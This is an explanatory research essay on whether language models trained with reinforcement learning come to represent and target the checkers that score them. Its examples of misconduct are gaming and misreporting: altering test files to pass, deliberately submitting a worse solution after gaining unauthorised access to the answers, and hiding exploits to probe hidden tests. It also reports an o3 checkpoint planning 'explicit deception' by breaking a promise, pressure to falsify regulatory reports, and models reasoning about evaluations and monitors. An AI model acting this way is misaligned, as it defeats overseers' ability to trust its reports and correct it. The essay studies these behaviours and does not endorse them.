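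The trained models agreed with users more, even though the test prompts did not contain the rubrics and so did not show what the judge had rewarded. Their answers depended on the users' claims, but the judge was a separate AI. A general tendency to agree, which requires no information about the judge, is enough to explain this result. The selection-only explanation can therefore account for some flattery that looks targeted, because the model may be flattering someone other than the checker.

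### Must a successful exploiter model its checker?

A defender of the selection-only explanation might say that a learned cue is not a model of anyone, so Llama could give bad advice to people who liked red without modelling them. A well-known theorem about control seems to contradict this. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that anything that controls a system as well as possible, without being needlessly complicated, must be a model of that system. If the theorem applied to exploits, a language model that reliably got past its checkers would have to model them.

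In the theorem, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable, which the theorem measures by entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the action of the simplest such regulator is a function of the system's state:

> R = h(S)

The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but this is unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one action for each state.

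If novices accept every bluff and reject every honest answer, and experts do the opposite, the only policy that always passes is to bluff to novices and be honest with experts. This policy's action is a function of who is checking, so it is a model of its checkers in Conant and Ashby's sense.

But if everyone accepts bluffs and rejects honest answers, the best policy is always to bluff. This also satisfies the theorem, because a function can have the same value for every input. The simulated hand in front of the ball would count as a model of its viewers for the same reason. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* argues that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model, and points out that predictable outcomes need not be good. A policy of being honest with novices and bluffing to experts would always fail, but it would satisfy the theorem as well as the policy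 that always passes.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that the good regulator theorem's proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied the state would count as a model. A corrected version of the theorem covers regulators that have to work from indirect information. It shows that such a regulator behaves as if it first reconstructed the state, but not that it actually does so. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* likewise objects that even if the right action can be calculated from the system's state, the regulator may not need the state to find that action.

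Wentworth then identifies conditions under which a regulator would need a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, receive information about the system before the decision it will face is specified, and store as little of that information as possible. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states would change the best action in at least one decision. What the regulator stores is then equivalent to a full set of those probabilities.

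Wentworth's conditions suggest that a single cue about the checker stops being enough when conversations cover several subjects. A model that only answers questions about stories can do well by storing whether the person seems to be a novice. If the same person might also ask about medicine, tax or a computer program, the best answer depends on what they can verify in each subject. But trained models are not optimal, and a language model can usually reread the whole conversation before each answer, so it doesn't have to store a compact summary of the person. The conditions therefore make a real model of the checker more plausible in varied conversations, but they don't prove that there is one.

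Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove more broadly that whenever an agent keeps its situation within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. Some of these beliefs are trivial. An observer can credit a doorstop with a belief about the door it holds open, but that belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues add that this model of the environment belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

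A model that always bluffs can do so without representing its checker. The model that gave bad advice to people who liked red is only slightly more complex, since its behaviour depends on one fact in the prompt. The model that had to learn about users from their replies comes a little closer to representing the checker. So the theorem and its successors don't show that targeting a checker requires a detailed model of it.

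### How much the explanation must concede

The selection-only explanation fails here in its strict form, as it did for the model that used the name of its checking function. Once the researchers had tied favourite colour to how users gave feedback, it carried information about the checker, and the model's behaviour depended on it. Defenders of the explanation may be right to reply that a cue is not a model of anyone, but they still have to concede that a model that targets its checkers is sensitive to cues about them.

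Selection without representation can explain exploits aimed at a particular checker without assuming that the model has a theory of that checker. Training on scores can connect a cue to an exploit even if the model has no information about why people with that cue reward it. None of the experiments on manipulation or flattery requires the model to track what a person can verify or how its own training works. They don't rule out such tracking either, and experiments that change a model's beliefs about its checker test for it more directly.

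This small concession matters a great deal in practice, because a model that responds to a single cue can use its exploits only on the people least likely to object, and it will look safe in any test that leaves the cue out. To find the exploit, developers would have to vary the users in their tests without knowing in advance which differences matter. The cue could be something few developers would think to vary, such as a user's favourite colour.

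## Whether trained models represent the checker

The chatbot that gave bad advice to people who liked red was using one fact from its prompt. A reward-seeking model could give the same advice because it believed its checker rewarded it. Both models would write the same answers and get the same training scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to change a model's beliefs or internal states and see whether its behaviour changes.

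### Habits that look like reward-seeking

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way of predicting which patterns of computation will end up controlling a trained model's behaviour. In this model, a pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it.

A coding model might earn reward partly from tests and partly from a reward model. A reward-seeking model would score well because it would work out what both checkers accept. A model with a patchwork of habits could score just as well by returning whatever value a visible test expects, praising the user's design and writing long comments. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe schemers, which pursue a different long-term goal, such as power, and satisfy the checkers to keep their influence. As long as the patchwork covers every situation in training, the scores don't favor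 any of the three explanations.

The differences would appear later. Given a new task with an unfamiliar checker, a reward-seeker would try to find out what the checker accepts, while a patchwork would apply its old habits whether or not they helped. If developers credibly offered a high reward for something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even if it expected them to retrain it afterwards. A schemer might refuse to avoid detection, and a patchwork would accept only if one of its habits happened to lead it to do so. It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do with no visible checker, but Mallen and Shlegeris think it might behave as if it could still be in training.

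They also argue that varied training works against patchworks of habits, because the model keeps getting tasks for which it has no suitable habit. But if a developer uses only a few kinds of checker, one habit for each may be enough.

### When reasoning about reward spreads

*Physics of RL* puts part of this argument into equations. Its author divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about its reward and those in which it relies on habits suited to the task. Let p be the share of rollouts with reasoning about reward, s their average score and h the average score of the others, with scores between 0 and 1. Then

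> average score = p × s + (1 − p) × h

The difference s − h is the skill gap. Training changes all three numbers at once. If it follows the ordinary gradient on their log odds (the logarithm of x/(1 − x) for a number x), the log odds change at these rates:

- the share that reasons about reward: p(1 − p)(s − h)
- the score with such reasoning: p × s(1 − s)
- the score without it: (1 − p) × h(1 − h)

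Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it scores better than habit. Each kind of rollout also improves with practice, and a rare kind gets little practice. The full model multiplies each rate by a constant, called a learnability, because some skills are easier to learn than others.

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of rollouts and passes 60% of those, while it relies on habits in the rest and passes 30%. With equal learnabilities, the habits' pass rate reaches 60% after about 5.3 units of training. By then, reasoning about reward has grown to only about 1.01% of rollouts, and it declines afterward. It started with twice the pass rate but lost because the habits got 99% of the practice. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if the habits improve slowly enough or if its own skill improves fast enough.

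Training on varied tasks changes the result if the tendency to reason about reward transfers between tasks better than habits do. Suppose this tendency transfers completely and neither skill transfers. If each unit of training covers N tasks, the tendency grows N times as fast, but the habits for each task improve at the same rate as before. With 10 tasks, the share of rollouts with reasoning about reward reaches about 1.1% before the habits catch up. With 1,000 tasks, it passes 50% after about 0.4 units, when the habits have improved only from 30% to 32%. The outcome reverses somewhere between 100 and 150 tasks. If the starting share is ten times smaller, reversing the outcome takes roughly ten times as many tasks. The post's simulations show a similar relation, with the number of tasks needed forming a nearly straight line against the starting share on logarithmic scales.

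The result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. Some habits, such as hard-coding expected outputs, also transfer well and could benefit just as much from variety.

The author warns against taking the details seriously. The equations treat reward-seeking as a single quantity, add up the transfer from different tasks, and assume that better habits don't help a model that reasons about reward. They probably would help, which would favour reward-seeking. One commenter pointed out that the equations leave out the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If a model needs the local skill anyway, also thinking about the checker may not help enough to justify that reasoning. The author wants to test the equations on small models in which researchers can measure or even set the skill gap and the transfer.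 Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is a later attempt to measure such pressures in actual training.

The toy model also covers a narrower case than representing the checker, since a model can use information it has about a test suite without reasoning about reward.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Animal psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To test this, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, in a study reported in 1981, trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them averse to the food by pairing it with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, it gave no food, so they couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. They still pressed less than rats that hadn't been made averse to the food. Their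 pressing therefore depended on information about what it produced, since a pure habit would have continued as before.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test for language models. The test changes which behaviour the model believes will earn reward, rather than making reward less attractive. This is more like convincing a rat that the food now comes from a different lever.

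To change the belief, they trained models on invented papers, news articles and memos that treated a false claim as true, much as Golechha and colleagues taught models about loopholes. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described the checker's criteria but never showed a model acting on them, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

Stating the checker's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise this as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the experiments, describes a model that decided to side with users because it thought the checker would reward that. Someone who saw only the model's choice would have mistaken it for loyalty to users.

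### Why the test needs two opposed beliefs

Suppose documents convince a model that its checker scores list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, higher than ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the checker. But it may instead be doing so because it assumes that users prefer them too, or simply because it has just read so much about them.

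Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the checker prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. They measured the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions. The table shows what three imaginary models might do.

| What drives the model | Checker prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Checker prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Difference |
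|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's preference | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Users' preference | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Having read a lot about comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The researchers had first tried the test with one belief at a time, on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The test failed because the models changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

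The test worked much better with opposed beliefs. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the checker or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified the party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the checker. The original model had already favoured the checker, and this version had learned its new preference least well, so the problem may have been the training rather than the test.

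### Broken promises in o3

The researchers then applied the test to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

They started with three coding-style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They made 36 models from each of four checkpoints, with different pairs of opposed beliefs, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Models from later checkpoints favored the checker more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the checker, such as one between users and the leadership. The trend toward the checker was strong on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises.

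A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the checker rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Checker rewards finishing, leadership demands honesty | Checker rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished |
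|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The choice of documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Somebody demanded honesty under both sets of documents, but the late checkpoint usually ignored the demand when it came from the leadership and usually obeyed it when it came from the checker. In a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the choice of documents again made a small difference in the early checkpoint and a large one in the late checkpoint.

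In one rollout that the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint restated that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It wrote that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and laid out a plan to make the promise and break it, which it described as "explicit deception".

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before training on either set of documents as it did when it believed the checker rewarded finishing. It may already have assumed that finishing was what counted. A strong habit of finishing tasks would also explain the 87%, but not the fall to 9% when it was the checker that required honesty.

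The researchers concluded that the trend could not be adequately explained by later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or remembering more of them because they reason for longer. Better absorption in general should also have widened the gaps between users and the leadership.

Selective memory is harder to rule out. In another rollout, the late checkpoint recalled the checker's preferred style of quotation marks but not the leadership's opposite preference. Training on automatically checked problems might make a model more likely to recall facts about checkers while programming. It would then follow the checker's preference partly because it had not recalled anyone else's. Its behaviour would still depend on a belief about the checker, but it would not have chosen the checker over the leadership.

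By the definition used here, the late checkpoint had a representation of the checker, but the researchers had planted the belief it acted on. The experiment shows that the model would act on such a belief. It doesn't show that the model held an accurate one during its original training, or that any exploit from that training depended on one. It also can't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, though this makes no difference to the selection-only explanation. The evidence for a trend comes from one training run.

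### Models that had learned to exploit tests

A model that only has a habit of editing test files should not change its code according to whether its checker favours list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues could therefore use the same test on two models that had learned exploits, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on programming problems until they learned to pass by altering the test files. The invented documents never mentioned such exploits.

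On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its choice between loops and comprehensions towards the checker's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The version that had learned exploits shifted by 86 points. For Kimi, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points. These results are consistent with Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to its training than Kimi did and reasoned more openly about reward.

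This is evidence against the view that training on flawed tests teaches only narrow tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov, who also trained these two models to exploit tests, guessed that their versions had learned a set of tricks and no general drive to get reward. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can adopt a style that it predicts the checker will reward, which takes almost no effort, without searching a maze for the file that computes its reward.

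The smaller change in Kimi is hard to interpret because all the documents were about OpenAI's checkers, users and leadership. Kimi comes from a different company, so it had less reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as an authority, and it might have responded more to documents about its own developer. The absolute size of the shift is therefore weaker evidence about Kimi than the fact that there was an increase.

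### An attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt during the ARENA 9.0 course to repeat the o3 result on a different model. The effect did not appear. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks supply the scores.

Olmo 3 suits this kind of experiment because anyone can inspect how it was trained. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, presents the release as covering the whole path from training data to finished model. The release includes checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so vigji could compare them and publish the documents, the trained versions and the test results. The o3 checkpoints are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment on them.

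The two experiments tested for the same thing in very different training runs. OpenAI's run aimed at high capability, and its checkpoints came from before any safety training. Olmo's checkpoints from before RLVR had already been trained to be useful assistants, which might have given them firmer habits of following users. OpenAI also probably used far more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. If the argument in *Physics of RL* is right, a shorter and less varied run should produce less reward-seeking, so Olmo's result is to be expected. But almost any negative result could be explained this way unless someone works out beforehand how much training and variety reward-seeking needs.

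The method may also have missed some reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns of this, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. Even then, models could often state a planted belief when asked directly but failed to recall it during a complicated task. A useful control would be a version of Olmo trained to seek high scores from its checker. If the test found no reward-seeking there either, a negative result for ordinary Olmo would be weak evidence. If the test detected the planted preference and still found no change after RLVR, that would be good evidence that this training had not made Olmo more reward-seeking.

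The Olmo result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with automatic checks always produces a large effect. It casts little doubt on the o3 measurements, because the models and their training differed so much.

### What models write about their checkers

Models sometimes mention their checkers without anyone planting a belief. OpenAI studied this in the same o3 run under the name "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. In alignment tests, the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of rollouts at the start of the run and 20.6% by the end, although the run itself included no such tests. Metagaming in general also rose on difficult engineering tasks. In at least one test, it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

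In another test, the model learned that a score above some threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. It reasoned about the evaluation more often as the run went on. This increase did not occur when the researchers changed the instructions so that a score *below* the threshold would stop deployment. The model seems to have reasoned about the evaluation mainly when it was relevant to deciding what to do.

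Reasoning about a checker doesn't always affect what a model does. In a test where a model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, a late checkpoint wrote much more about oversight and reward than an early one, but misbehaved about as often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the checker in 30–32% of rollouts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. At least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the checker.

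The paper also mentions two exploits by newer models that are hard to explain as habits. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, explaining that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's explanation might not be the real cause, but it is hard to see why else it would prefer a worse solution. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden test suite. An agent that looks for information about its checker is very likely to use that information.

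A model that stops writing about its checker may still represent it. In the test with regulatory reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of rollouts in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the o3 model that OpenAI released, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether safety training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or had taught it to keep quiet about oversight.

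### Signs inside the network

Researchers can look for unwritten thoughts in a model's internal activity. Anthropic describes two such investigations in its system cards, which report its own tests of new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises both investigations.

Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a checker in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention scoring and the model wrote nothing about it. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the monitor's error rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged one episode in 20 would give the same figure for a model with no such awareness, while one that missed most cases would greatly understate how common awareness was. Even a perfect monitor would not establish that the model used the information, only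 that it was present.

Anthropic used simple classifiers to read Claude Fable 5's internal activity and found that the model distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were harder. During training, this distinction became clearer and the model's unwritten reasoning about checkers increased. The researchers then steered against the model's representation of the checker by changing its internal activity to weaken that representation while the model worked. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

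This is the most direct evidence that a leading model represents the checker in the sense used here. The classifiers suggest that an internal state carries the information, and the steering suggests that behaviour depends on that state. Wu and Tang did not try steering with the evaluation-awareness direction in their small models.

The fall in reward doesn't show that exploits depended on the representation of the checker. A model that represents the tests may handle unusual inputs more carefully and pass honestly, so weakening the representation could reduce honest passes too. Steering can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the intended concept. To isolate the effect on exploits, researchers could count exploits and honest passes separately and compare the result with equally strong changes in unrelated directions. If only exploits fell, and only when researchers weakened the representation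 of the checker, the selection-only explanation would be much less plausible for those exploits.

### Whether the representation came first

Selection could first produce an exploit that doesn't depend on the checker, and training could later connect it to a representation of the checker. In the earlier example with rushed raters, the model was bluffing before training linked its bluffs to the rater's lack of time. A researcher who examined only the finished model would find the link and might conclude that it caused the first bluff.

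The published results on Redwood's models don't show whether representing the checker led to the exploits or resulted from them, because the comparison is between the original models and the trained ones. The original gpt-oss-120b already shifted by 33 points towards the checker, so it had some tendency to act on beliefs about checkers before it learned these exploits. That tendency may have helped it find them. Alternatively, the model may have found the first exploits by chance, and repeated success then made it more attentive to its checker. Claude Fable 5's growing ability to distinguish exploitable environments could likewise have caused its exploits or resulted from them.

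The o3 run gives better evidence about whether reasoning about checkers came before frequent exploits. OpenAI observed very few successful exploits in the training environments while this reasoning increased, so rewards for exploits were probably not the main reason it spread. Thinking about what a checker will accept may have helped the model pass honestly, or it may have accompanied something else that did. Either way, the late checkpoint was ready to use information about checkers before exploits had become common. Beigi and colleagues similarly found, with flawed coding tests, that their models could tell what the tests would accept before they exploited them often. Neither result shows that this information caused the later exploits.

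Researchers who save checkpoints often enough could test this more directly. They could take the first rollout that contains an exploit, go back to the version of the model that wrote it, and calculate how probable that exact text was before and after weakening the representation of the checker. If the probability hardly changed, the first exploit probably did not need the representation, even if the finished model relied on it. If the probability fell sharply while that of ordinary solutions stayed about the same, selection would have started from an exploit that already depended on information about the checker.
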